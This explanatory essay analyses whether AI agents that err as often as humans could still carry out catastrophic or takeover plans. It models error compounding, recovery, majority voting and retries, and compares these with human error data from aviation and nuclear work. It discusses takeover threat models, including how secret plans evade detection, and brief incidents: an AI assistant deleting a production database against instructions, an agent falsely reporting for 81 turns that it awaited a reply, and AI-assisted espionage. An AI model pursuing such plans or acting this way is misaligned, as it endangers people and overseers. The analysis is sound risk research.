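# Whether AI systems that err as often as humans could still cause a catastrophe

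## The dispute over error rates and danger

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as running programs or using websites, with little or no human help. AI agents make mistakes, as do people, including those whose work the agents increasingly do. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether these mistakes limit how much harm an AI system could cause. Some hold that an actor this unreliable could not carry out a plan that kills very many people or takes lasting control from them. Others answer that people have completed wars, conquests and frauds while making mistakes most of the way, so frequent errors offer little protection. Much of the dispute arises because the two camps often mean different things by "errors".

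### The objection

One view is that unreliable AI is a nuisance to its users but no great danger to anyone else, because a catastrophic plan has many steps. The planner must find money, obtain equipment, deceive suppliers and stay hidden for months, and an AI agent could make a mistake at any point. The chances of error compound, so even if mistakes are rare, at least one is almost certain over thousands of steps.

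Even the best AI systems make mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) assembled 544 prompts that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family of four related prompts.

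Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, gave the argument its best-known mathematical form. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and bases each choice on the text so far, including its own earlier output. LeCun assumed that every token has the same chance e of straying from the set of correct answers, so the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as the answer grows. The formula appears in *Objective-Driven AI*, notes on a keynote he gave in July 2023. In a Harvard lecture of the same name, LeCun (2024) argued that nobody could fix the problem "without a major redesign". He was still calling such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

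LeCun argued that nobody could make chatbots factual or controllable. His argument was not about catastrophe, and as a forecast it is now out of date. His 2024 slides said these models were bad at reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as databases. Models that still write one token at a time have since become very good at mathematics. Kelly and colleagues list among their recent gains AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, with every step formally verified by computer. One false step spoils a proof, so under the formula a long correct proof should be almost impossible.

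The argument's algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) acknowledges in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The problem is that it assumes the chance of error never changes, errors are independent of one another, and the model never corrects one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The assumption that the model never corrects an error is a more serious weakness. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an early online rebuttal, observed that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer, review it and replace it. Its chance of ending up wrong can then fall as the text gets longer.

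The failure LeCun had in mind did happen. The same discussion describes early versions of ChatGPT annotating a chess game. The model would write that a queen had been captured when it had not, treat this as true, and go on to give impossible moves. A checker such as Lean, a program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof, fixes this because the model can drop a bad step and try another. Almost no plans outside mathematics and programming have such a checker, so LeCun's objection still has some force there.

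Its recent versions drop the tokens and talk about actions. Witkin (2026), in *AI's Reliability Gap*, went through ten benchmarks, many of them modelled on real office work, and found no model close to 90% on any of them. If AI cannot replace office workers, Witkin concluded, it will certainly not "string together thousands, or even millions" of precise actions in order to take over the world. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, considers four routes to an AI takeover, one of which has an AI running a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught, and argues that every one of them needs AIs "reliable enough to pull it off". He also cites a study of AI agents that companies had put to work, in which 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened. (That figure reflects what the designers allow, so it is weak evidence about what the agents could do on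 a longer leash.)

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is a current proponent of the broader view that unreliability holds AI back. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, Naam (2026) uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI inside those companies manages far shorter tasks than influential forecasts had projected. He writes more about the pace of progress than about catastrophe. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published two months earlier, Naam (2026) expects very rapid improvement without a sudden leap to superintelligence, but concedes that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

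Witkin and Skorburg also hedge. Witkin is unsure whether AI will stay unreliable. Skorburg expects the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably to close eventually, and he finds the gap reassuring only about a sudden takeover. He thinks unreliable agents that people have wired into weapons or infrastructure are likely to cause a disaster. An error-prone system can do great harm by accident, but the objection is about deliberate plans, which need many things in a row to go right.

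### The reply and the counter-reply

The usual reply is that the objection would apply equally to people. People err constantly, and if their errors compounded as the objection requires, no army would have won a long war and no company would have finished a large program. A reader commenting on Witkin's essay made the same point about software. Almost every software failure goes back to a human mistake, and the industry manages this by having other people review and test the work. AI systems could check each other's work in the same way.

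The best-known argument related to this reply is Kokotajlo's (2020) *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay on the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early sixteenth century. He argued that small forces have occasionally seized huge regions despite having few resources, only a modest edge in technology and cunning, little local knowledge and bitter infighting. In his view, this makes a takeover by a modestly superior AI less implausible than people tend to think. Kokotajlo said that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, and readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. The essay bears only indirectly on error rates. The conquerors must have made many mistakes, since they knew so little about the empires they invaded, but they still succeeded.

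The reply is logically strong but narrow. One error-prone actor who finished a vast project is enough to refute the claim that frequent errors make such projects impossible. But that example gives no reason to believe that AI systems share whatever allowed the actor to succeed.

Some people argue that humans are very reliable, at least where it matters. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, supports this with rough estimates for drivers, pilots and surgeons, including about one traffic death for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Machine-learning models of the time were several orders of magnitude less reliable. If people almost never make fatal mistakes, then pointing to human fallibility doesn't show that a fallible AI could carry out a dangerous plan.

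The essay counts deaths, though, and mistakes rarely cause deaths. One commenter noted that a driver makes many decisions in every mile and can correct most of the bad ones with another decision. Others gave part of the credit to the engineers who design roads and cars, and to the surgeons who spent generations making surgery less deadly. Drivers therefore achieve their extreme reliability on roads designed to limit the harm from their mistakes. Conquerors and plotters have no such protection, and their opponents try to make every mistake as damaging as possible, so the human record in hostile and unfamiliar settings is better evidence on the present question than traffic statistics.

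The essay's leading example, self-driving cars, is also out of date. In 2022 they seemed permanently stuck in testing. By June 2026, Skorburg reports, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo needed over a decade to achieve this and began in a marked-off area of suburban Phoenix with new roads and dependable sunshine. So machines can match or beat human reliability in a setting that their makers have carefully prepared, but Waymo's record doesn't show how soon AI agents will do so in open settings.

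### Three questions that get confused

The reply and the counter-reply are both partly right, because they concern different quantities. The *error rate per step* is the chance that any one action in a plan goes wrong. *Reliability* is the chance that an actor completes a task, or a whole plan, correctly. *Recovery* means noticing and repairing an error before it ruins the plan. A *plan-ending error* is one that nobody can repair, for instance because it exposes a secret plan to people who will stop it. *Dangerous competence* is enough ability to carry out a plan that kills very many people or takes lasting control from them. An actor may have it while making mistakes every day, provided few of them are plan-ending.

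An actor's error rate is the easiest thing to measure, and most discussion of unreliable AI refers to it. The share of those errors that ruin the actor's plan is a separate matter, and it depends on the surroundings and on how well the actor can recover. A programmer who makes a mistake may only have to run the program again, but a conspirator who emails the wrong person may ruin the whole plot.

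Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a related distinction between frequency and severity. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on two sets of tasks, and scored how often an agent broke a rule separately from how much harm the breach did. They left the resulting safety score out of their overall average because an average would hide a rare disaster. By severity they mean harm to the people an agent serves, which can be quite different from harm to the agent's plan. They mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database against explicit instructions. The deletion was a grave failure for the owner, but it would have advanced the plan of an agent attempting sabotage.

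The danger also depends on how many errors the plan allows, which has little to do with the actor. Witkin and Skorburg both explain that the same success rate can produce very different results. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 80% of attempts. In four attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 41% chance of succeeding every time. Both writers stress the lower figure, because someone who hires an accountant needs every return to be right. A thief who tries the same trick on four companies needs it to work only once. Real plots mix the two situations. A group may be able to fail in its workshop as often as it likes, but be stopped by a single failure that the police notice.

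LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate is fixed, that no error can be corrected, and that a correct answer contains no errors. Witkin's inference from office work to world takeover makes a milder assumption of the same kind, that a takeover would need at least the consistency an employer demands. That may be true of some plans, but each kind of plan needs its own argument, which the benchmarks do not provide.

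### How human and AI error may differ

Even if a human with a given error rate could carry out some terrible plan, an AI agent with the same error rate might fail. People who doubt the comparison point to three possible differences. The first is error awareness. People often notice their own mistakes without being told, while an AI agent may carry on without noticing. The second is social correction, in which colleagues, rivals and critics catch and repair one person's errors. The third is institutional redundancy, the spare people, checks and procedures that keep one failure from causing a whole organization to fail.

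Early evidence on whether agents can recognize their own errors is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. On simulated customer service, models have also become better at rating their successes higher than their failures. On general research tasks they have not, and some of the newest models did worse. An agent that correctly estimates that it fails a fifth of its tasks, but can't tell which ones, is poorly placed to correct its mistakes.

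Human cases can test how much these supports matter. Airline crews and the Apollo missions test whether skilled people with extensive help seldom err or mostly catch their errors in time. The conquest of Mexico between 1519 and 1521 tests whether a small force far from home can recover from grave mistakes. Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which depended on secrecy for decades, tests whether a plan that one exposure would end can survive its author's carelessness. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, trained scientists and the wish to kill on a huge scale, so its history tests how far such a group gets when it keeps making errors.

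The evidence on AI systems is more recent. Timed comparisons of AI agents and people on long tasks test whether an agent's chances of success fall faster than a person's as the work goes on. A 2025 espionage campaign, in which hackers left most of the work to an AI agent, is evidence of what an agent that makes mistakes can still achieve against real targets. Groups of AI agents that check one another provide evidence on whether AI systems can correct one another's mistakes, as people do, or tend to make the same mistakes and so miss them.

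## How much reliability a long plan needs

An actor, human or AI, that makes an error on 1% of steps will make ten errors on average in a 1,000-step plan. Whether the plan succeeds depends on what happens after each error. The rates used here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true ones for a real plot.

If every error is fatal, the actor has to get all 1,000 steps right, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, about 0.004%, or one in 23,000. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of how AI agents fail, note that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of a run without errors drops below one half at just 69 steps. Doubling the length of a plan squares its chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this rule roughly fits AI agents on one set of research-engineering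 tasks.

An actor who could not correct mistakes would need an error rate of about one in 1,400 steps to have an even chance of finishing a 1,000-step plan, and about one in 9,500 to have a 90% chance.

### Recovery

Let e be the error rate per step, n the number of steps, and r the share of errors that the actor notices and repairs before they ruin the plan. A step can leave the plan intact in two ways. The actor may get it right, which has a chance of 1 − e, or get it wrong and repair it, which has a chance of e × r. Together these come to 1 − e + er, or 1 − e(1 − r). The quantity e(1 − r) is therefore the chance that a step produces an error nobody repairs, which in this model ends the plan. The plan succeeds only if that never happens in n steps, so its chance of success is

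(1 − e(1 − r))^n

When r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If 1% of steps go wrong and 95% of those errors are repaired, e(1 − r) is 0.05%, and the chance of finishing a 1,000-step plan with no unrepaired error is 0.9995^1000, or about 61%. If 99% are repaired, the chance is about 90%.

| Share of errors repaired | Unrepaired errors expected in 1,000 steps | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
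| 0% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 2 | 14% |
| 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The chance of finishing a plan depends almost entirely on the expected number of unrepaired errors, n × e × (1 − r), where n is the number of steps, e is the error rate per step, and r is the share of errors repaired. Halving the error rate therefore helps as much as halving the share of errors that go unrepaired. In a 1,000-step plan, an actor who errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs nothing finishes 37% of the time. An actor who errs on 5% of steps but repairs 99% of the errors finishes 61% of the time, despite making about fifty mistakes.

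The value of r depends as much on the surroundings as on the actor. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by AI agents and marked the first mistake in each. Agents repairing software overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed it. Agents operating computers usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they got much less feedback on whether a repair had worked. These are rates per run, so they cannot be used directly as values of r. Similarly, in *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error, but did badly when no error signal prompted them. A plotter gets few such signals, since the police do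 not tell suspects when they open an investigation.

The formula also leaves out the steps that repairs take, and the actor can make errors in those steps too. If each repair takes 50 extra steps at the same 1% error rate, the plan grows to about 2,000 steps, and the chance of success falls from 61% to 37%. If each takes 100, every repair produces on average one new error to repair, and the work never ends. Recovery can save a long plan only if repairs are typically short compared with the gaps between errors.

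### Checking by other people

Colleagues may catch mistakes that an actor cannot spot itself. Suppose three actors work out each step independently and the group follows the majority. A step fails only if at least two of them get it wrong. The chance of exactly two errors is 3e²(1 − e) and the chance of three is e³, which add up to 3e² − 2e³. At a 1% error rate, that is about 0.03% per step, so a 1,000-step plan succeeds about 74% of the time even if no actor ever repairs a mistake. With five actors voting, it would succeed about 99% of the time.

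These figures assume that the actors err independently. Errors can instead be correlated, meaning that several actors tend to make them together and so don't catch each other's. Suppose all three actors share a tenth of their errors. These shared errors occur on 0.1% of steps and always win the vote. Each actor also errs independently on 0.9% of steps, but the vote reduces this to about 0.024%. The combined error rate is 0.124% per step, which lowers the plan's chance of success from 74% to about 29%. Adding voters hardly helps, because the shared errors alone keep the chance below 37%. Safety engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries model equipment failures in much the same way and call the shared fraction the β-factor.

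Independence is hard to get, even for people who set out to get it. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority output. The method helps only if programs written independently also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested this assumption. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) analyzed 27 versions that programmers at two universities had prepared from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but the number of inputs on which several versions failed was substantially higher than independence would predict. Copies of a single AI model are much cheaper than 27 programmers, but they probably fail together more often, since they share everything they learned.

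The voting calculation also assumes that nobody miscounts the votes. If the counter gets 1% of steps wrong, the three voters finish the plan about 0.003% of the time, slightly less often than one actor working alone. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures printed in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether anyone could build a reliable machine when every part, including the parts that count the votes, sometimes fails. Animal brains suggested that the answer was yes. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts that he had noticed that they carry out long chains of computation reliably although their components are noisy.

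Von Neumann's parts were idealized switches, each of which gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε, independently of everything else. If three inputs are each wrong with probability η, a part that takes their majority is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When ε, the failure rate of each part, is below one sixth, repeated voting keeps the error rate steady instead of letting it grow with every stage. Parts that fail 8% of the time can keep the error rate at about 10%. When ε is one sixth or more, the error rate approaches 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

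One sixth is the limit in the best case. Von Neumann's proof that triplication works for any network needed ε below 0.73%, and his construction roughly tripled the number of parts with each stage added to the longest chain. A calculation 160 stages deep would have needed more parts than there are electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed multiplexing, which needs fewer parts. Each signal travels on a bundle of thousands of lines, and the bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines carry "yes" and as "no" if at most 7% do. Special stages repeatedly bring the lines back toward unanimity. Large enough bundles can make the machine as reliable as anyone likes, provided ε is below 1.07%. The 1% in the running example is thus too high for the triplication proof and only just low enough for multiplexing.

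Multiplexing still requires many extra parts. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each failing on 0.5% of its operations, would need about 14,000 copies of every line to run for eight hours between errors. He also admitted that a constant error rate, unaffected by time or earlier inputs, was unrealistic. He warned that without random shuffling of the lines, it could happen that "the machine remembers its mistakes" and perpetuates them. His result proves that frequent small failures need not add up to a large one. But the proof requires thousands of independent parts, and a group of plotters usually has only a handful of members, who trained together and believe the same things.

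### Repeated tries

Some plans can fail without ruining the planner, who can then try again. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each try. An actor who repairs only 70% of errors has about a 5% chance of completing the 1,000 steps on one try, but about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of completing them at least once in 20 tries.

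That assumes a failure costs nothing except time. Let c be the chance that a failed try ends the whole campaign, through arrest, defeat or bankruptcy. The actor reaches the next try only by failing without being ruined, which has a chance of q = (1 − p)(1 − c). Success on the first try has a chance of p, on the second pq, on the third pq², and so on. Over k tries these add up to

p × (1 − q^k) / (1 − q)

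If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, a campaign of up to 20 tries has about a 33% chance of success. If each failure has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance of success is about 10%, only twice the 5% chance of a single try. More tries would barely raise either figure. With no limit on tries, the 33% rises only to 34%, because by the twentieth try the campaign has nearly always succeeded or been ended by a failure.

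The tries also have to be independent. A 5% chance might mean that the plan has a one-in-twenty chance of being workable at all, and then 20 tries are no better than one.

Retrying parts of a plan helps even more than retrying whole plans. Suppose the 1,000 steps are divided into ten stages of 100, and the actor can tell at the end of each stage whether it went right and redo it if not. Each stage has a 37% chance of going perfectly, so it takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole plan takes about 2,700 steps. An actor that keeps retrying is certain to finish, even if it can only correct errors by redoing whole stages. If it had to restart the plan after each failure, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average.

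### Three kinds of plan

The error rate has been 1% throughout, yet the chance of success has ranged from 0.004% to near certainty. At a given error rate, success depends on how many steps cannot be undone, how many tries the actor gets and the consequences of a visible failure. Wang and colleagues observe that a test database can be restored to its earlier state but a sent message cannot be unsent. If 20 of the 1,000 steps cannot be undone and the actor repairs 95% of errors on the rest, the chance of success is about 50%, compared with 61% when every step can be undone. With 100 irreversible steps, it is about 23%.

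In an open attack, such as an invasion, the enemy sees the attacker's mistakes but is already fighting, so a single mistake seldom ends the campaign. The attacker loses soldiers, supplies or time, and can recover while enough of these remain. An attacker with large reserves can therefore make mistakes constantly and still win, while one without reserves may have to get a single battle right.

A long plan is much harder to carry out in secret, because anyone who notices an error may act on it. If outsiders notice and act on one error in four, and the plotter repairs all the others, the 1,000-step plan succeeds only about 8% of the time. Adding people can also lower the chance of success. If everyone who knows the secret has a 0.05% chance per step of giving it away, one plotter keeps it for 1,000 steps 61% of the time, but three keep it only 22% of the time. With that risk of exposure, the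 three voters succeed about 17% of the time, compared with 74% in the open. A lone plotter who repairs 95% of his own errors succeeds 37% of the time. Human reliability may largely depend on social correction and institutional redundancy, and secrecy removes much of their benefit.

Someone could also gain power slowly and lawfully, by building companies, winning contracts, financing politicians and making other people dependent on the result. A company's failure is visible but isn't a crime, so it seldom stops the founder from starting another. This means c is close to zero and the number of tries is large, so an actor with a 5% chance on each venture will probably succeed at one of them. High reliability matters least for this kind of plan. The obstacles are competitors and time, since a twenty-year plan gives legislatures, courts and rivals that long to notice and respond. The actor also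 has to turn lawful influence into lasting control at some point, and may get only one try at that step.

### What the model leaves out

The chance of a perfect run also depends on how the errors are spread across the steps. Suppose the actor always gets 980 of the 1,000 steps right and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of a perfect run drops from one in 23,000 to one in a million. If the plan includes a step that the actor cannot do, it will fail whatever the average error rate.

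Differences between whole plans have the opposite effect. If half of all plans have an error rate of 0.1% per step and half have 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but an actor who picks a plan at random and corrects no errors succeeds about 18% of the time, nearly always because the plan was an easy one. Ord makes a similar point about tests that mix easy and hard tasks, where success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. A plotter could also choose an easy plan deliberately, so the plan that matters most for safety is the easiest one that would cause a catastrophe. An average over many tasks may be a poor guide to that plan's chance of success.

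One error can also lead to others. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. They model such cases with three states: clean, contaminated (an error is present but has not yet ruined the run) and failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If the agent never clears an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of clearing one, about 60% do.

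The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. A contaminated run that has a 25% chance of repair and a 5% chance of failure at each step is repaired five times out of six. With r = 5/6, the formula gives (1 − 0.03 × 1/6)^100, or 61%. A delay between an error and its damage therefore has little effect on the formula's accuracy, as long as r is the share of errors that the actor repairs in time.

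Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives the wrong answer when an error makes the next step harder. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Hard tasks also produce clusters of errors, so the first error may not have caused all the later ones. At the software rates, an agent errs on about one step in 21. If those errors were independent, 0.7% of 100-step runs would contain none. Because they cluster, nearly 5% of runs are free of errors, and the remaining runs contain more errors on average than they would if errors were independent.

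*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that capable models running a simulated vending-machine business made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The survey calls independent compounding, the assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". An attacker who can tolerate many failures needs only one successful run.

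Finally, opponents respond. In the example of 20 tries, each with a 5% chance of success and no risk of ruin, the chance of at least one success is 64%. If defenders learn enough from each failure to cut the next try's chance by a fifth, that falls to about 22%. If the attacker learns and each try is a tenth more likely to work than the one before, it rises to about 96%. Defenders also make mistakes. A bank may ignore a warning, and the police may interview a plotter and let him go. The share of errors that end a secret plan therefore depends partly on how often the people who are supposed to stop it make mistakes.

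## Airline crews and Apollo: how skilled people catch their errors

Researchers have counted human errors for decades in nuclear plants, offices and airline cockpits, though nobody has counted them in a real plot. The people in these workplaces are trained and want to get things right, so their error rates give a fair idea of how often competent people make mistakes.

### Measured error rates

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) estimated how often nuclear plant operators would make particular mistakes. The final edition, from 1983, estimates that an operator who ticks off each step on a short written list skips about one item in 1,000. With a long list and no ticking, the operator skips one in 100. An operator who has a written procedure but doesn't use it skips one in 20. In an emergency that threatens the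 operator's life, even an experienced person gets about a quarter of the steps wrong when the task calls for diagnosis and decisions. Many of these numbers are expert judgments extrapolated from other kinds of work. Decades later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still included expert judgment in its human error data.

Error counts are firmer for office work. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, they got 3.9% of cells wrong. In four large collections of code inspections from industry, programmers got between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines wrong. Panko puts the usual error rate for simple but nontrivial mental work at 1% to 5% of actions, so the 1% rate in the previous section's examples is at the low end for a human.

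At an error rate of 3.9% per cell, a chain of 25 calculations has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and a chain of 100 has a 98% chance. Inspectors who spent days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them. That share may be higher than for spreadsheets in general, because most of the inspectors were commercial auditors, whose clients may send them spreadsheets they already distrust. The organizations that relied on these spreadsheets mostly kept operating. A wrong total can cost a company money, but it rarely ends the company, and many wrong totals are close enough to the right one.

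Stress affects error rates more than experience does. Panko reports that novices typically make about twice as many errors as experienced workers, and that error rates hardly fall after about six months on a task. In a table that Panko reprints from Swain and Guttmann, moderately high stress doubles an experienced worker's error rate on step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five on tasks that require diagnosis. Very low stress also doubles the rate, presumably because bored people stop paying attention.

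People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. A programmer who inspects code alone finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in it. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. In one study Panko cites, experienced developers inspected a spreadsheet with 14 planted errors. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest error, and nobody caught all 14. Software companies therefore inspect code in teams of three or more. The Society of Actuaries (2008) reports Panko's finding that groups of four found two-thirds more errors than people working alone, while pairs did not do significantly better than individuals.

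### In the cockpit

Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, led a project that put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights. The observers promised the crews confidentiality, since pilots who fear punishment follow procedure while anyone is watching. *On error management* (Helmreich, 2000) reported an average of two errors per flight across more than 3,500 flights. More than half were deliberate breaches of procedure, such as doing a checklist from memory. Crews who broke rules were 1.4 times as likely to make other kinds of error.

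Airlines differed widely around this average. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) compared three airlines and counted an error as consequential if it put the aircraft in a riskier state or led to another error. Multiplying the paper's two figures gives the number of consequential errors per 100 flights.

| Airline | Errors per flight | Share with consequences | Consequential errors per 100 flights |
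|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 18% | 15 |
| B | 1.9 | 25% | 48 |
| C | 2.5 | 7% | 18 |

Crews at airline C made almost three times as many errors as crews at airline A, but the number of errors that had consequences was nearly the same at both. Airline C's crews may not have been better at recovering from errors. Their flights averaged only 0.4 outside difficulties, such as bad weather or high ground, compared with 3.3 at airline A, so their mistakes may have mattered less.

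*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports on the project's later and larger collection, which covers 4,532 flights at 25 airlines. Observers recorded 13,675 errors, or about three per flight, with at least one on 80% of flights. Crews did not notice, or did not respond to, about 45% of them. Only about 25% of all errors led to anything worse, with 19% putting the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or altitude, and 6% leading to a further error. At least a fifth of all errors therefore had no effect on the flight even though the crew did not respond, which suggests that a good part of what looks like skill at recovery is the margin for error in routine flying.

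Fatal errors are extremely rare by comparison. *Humans are very reliable agents* reports about 40 million commercial flights a year before the pandemic and a handful of fatal crashes. At three errors per flight, that is 120 million errors a year, of which fewer than one in ten million ended in a fatal crash.

Airlines rely heavily on cross-checking, in which one pilot flies and the other monitors. Merritt and Klinect found that crews who monitored and cross-checked well made fewer errors and let fewer of them get worse. Forgetting to cross-check was itself one of the most common procedural errors the observers recorded. In one example, a pilot enters the approach for runway 26R instead of 26L, the crew misses the mistake in the required cross-check, and the plane starts flying toward the wrong runway. Merritt and Klinect advise such a crew to switch off the autopilot, fly to 26L by hand,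 and work out what went wrong later.

People don't always fix the problems they notice. About 5% of the flights had an unstable approach, with the plane outside the airline's limits for a safe landing, and only 5% of those crews broke off the landing to try again. Training can change such habits. At Continental Airlines, observers found 70% fewer unstable approaches in 2000 than in 1996, after the airline had shown its pilots the first results and given them a one-day course on managing errors.

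When both pilots miss an error, someone on the ground may see it. For a master's thesis, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, Alexander (1998) analyzed 245 incident reports that airline pilots had filed with a US safety database. In the reports that showed who caught the error, it was an air traffic controller in 53% of cases, the pilot who made it in 24% and the other pilot in 19%. These shares would be quite different for all errors, because pilots seldom report slips they correct within seconds, and because two-thirds of the reports concerned altitude or course, which controllers can see on radar.

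A second checker also helps less if the two people think alike. Suppose a person working alone would make a certain error 1% of the time. Once a colleague has made the same error, Swain and Guttmann's final handbook raises that figure to about 6% if the two depend on each other slightly, 15% if moderately and 50% if strongly. Even a checker who uses written instructions misses about one routine error in ten. Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable, as the calculations in the previous section showed, and nuclear engineers have long assumed that people in the same control room make many of the same errors.

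### Slips and mistaken plans

Whether people notice their own errors depends on the kind of error. The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips, lapses and mistakes, which *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) illustrates with making coffee. Someone who absent-mindedly pours milk into the machine instead of water has made a slip, because the plan was right but the action was wrong. Someone who forgets that the coffee is ready has had a lapse. Someone who boils the water before putting it in the machine has made a mistake, because the plan itself was wrong.

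A person who slips can see that something other than what they intended has happened, but when the plan itself is mistaken, everything seems to go as intended. Reason wrote, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation has quoted, that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods", and people may dispute them even after somebody points them out.

The brain also stops some slips before they happen. Blavier and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers had to choose quickly between two responses. Just before a volunteer gave the right response, sensors on the arm often detected a contraction in the muscle for the wrong one, too weak to produce a movement. These abandoned errors were ten times as common as actual errors. Measured error rates therefore already reflect some correction.

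Alexander gathered the detection figures from earlier studies. In Carl Martin Allwood's study, 16 people thought aloud while solving statistics problems. They noticed 87% of their errors in carrying out a method, but only 52% of their errors in choosing one. Antonio Rizzo and colleagues gave 16 people tasks on a database, and the participants detected 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. In one version of the experiment, they missed 5% of their slips and lapses and 32% of the mistakes they made in unfamiliar situations. In the other version, the two rates were almost equal, at 16% and 18%.

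The belief that other people catch most mistaken plans comes largely from research in control rooms. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1984 study by David Woods in which operators easily noticed their own errors of execution but needed an outsider to spot a wrong diagnosis. An operator who has settled on an explanation tends to fit new evidence to it. In *Behind Human Error* (1994), Woods and colleagues compare a wrong intention to a common-mode failure, a single fault that disables several parts at once. An operator with a wrong intention may both leave out the right actions and carry out wrong ones that fit the mistaken explanation.

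The results from other settings are less clear. In Alexander's sample of incident reports, pilots detected 12 of the 24 errors they made in situations that were new to them, a higher share than for errors in routine actions, though that may reflect which errors get reported. For *Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994), people kept diaries in which they recorded nearly 600 of their everyday slips and mistakes. According to Alexander, somebody else had to point out only 15.6% of these errors, but the diaries could not include errors that the diarists never became aware of.

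People may notice almost none of their errors without feedback. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer watched nine nurses give medicines and counted 93 errors, mostly doses that were missed, wrong or unordered. The nurses noticed none of them. The researchers estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, compared with 36 reports. A patient who gets the wrong dose often looks no different from one who is just ill, and the nurses had no routine for checking what they gave against the doctor's order. An office worker, a nurse and a pilot may therefore make errors at similar rates but have very different chances of catching and correcting them.

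### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

The best-known figure in *Humans are very reliable agents* is that drivers make one fatal error in about ten billion decisions, which seems impossible to reconcile with error rates of 1% to 5%. The essay starts from the US rate of one traffic death per 100 million miles and assumes 100 decisions per mile. The same method gives pilots one fatal error in a billion chances to crash the plane. The essay describes both figures as rough.

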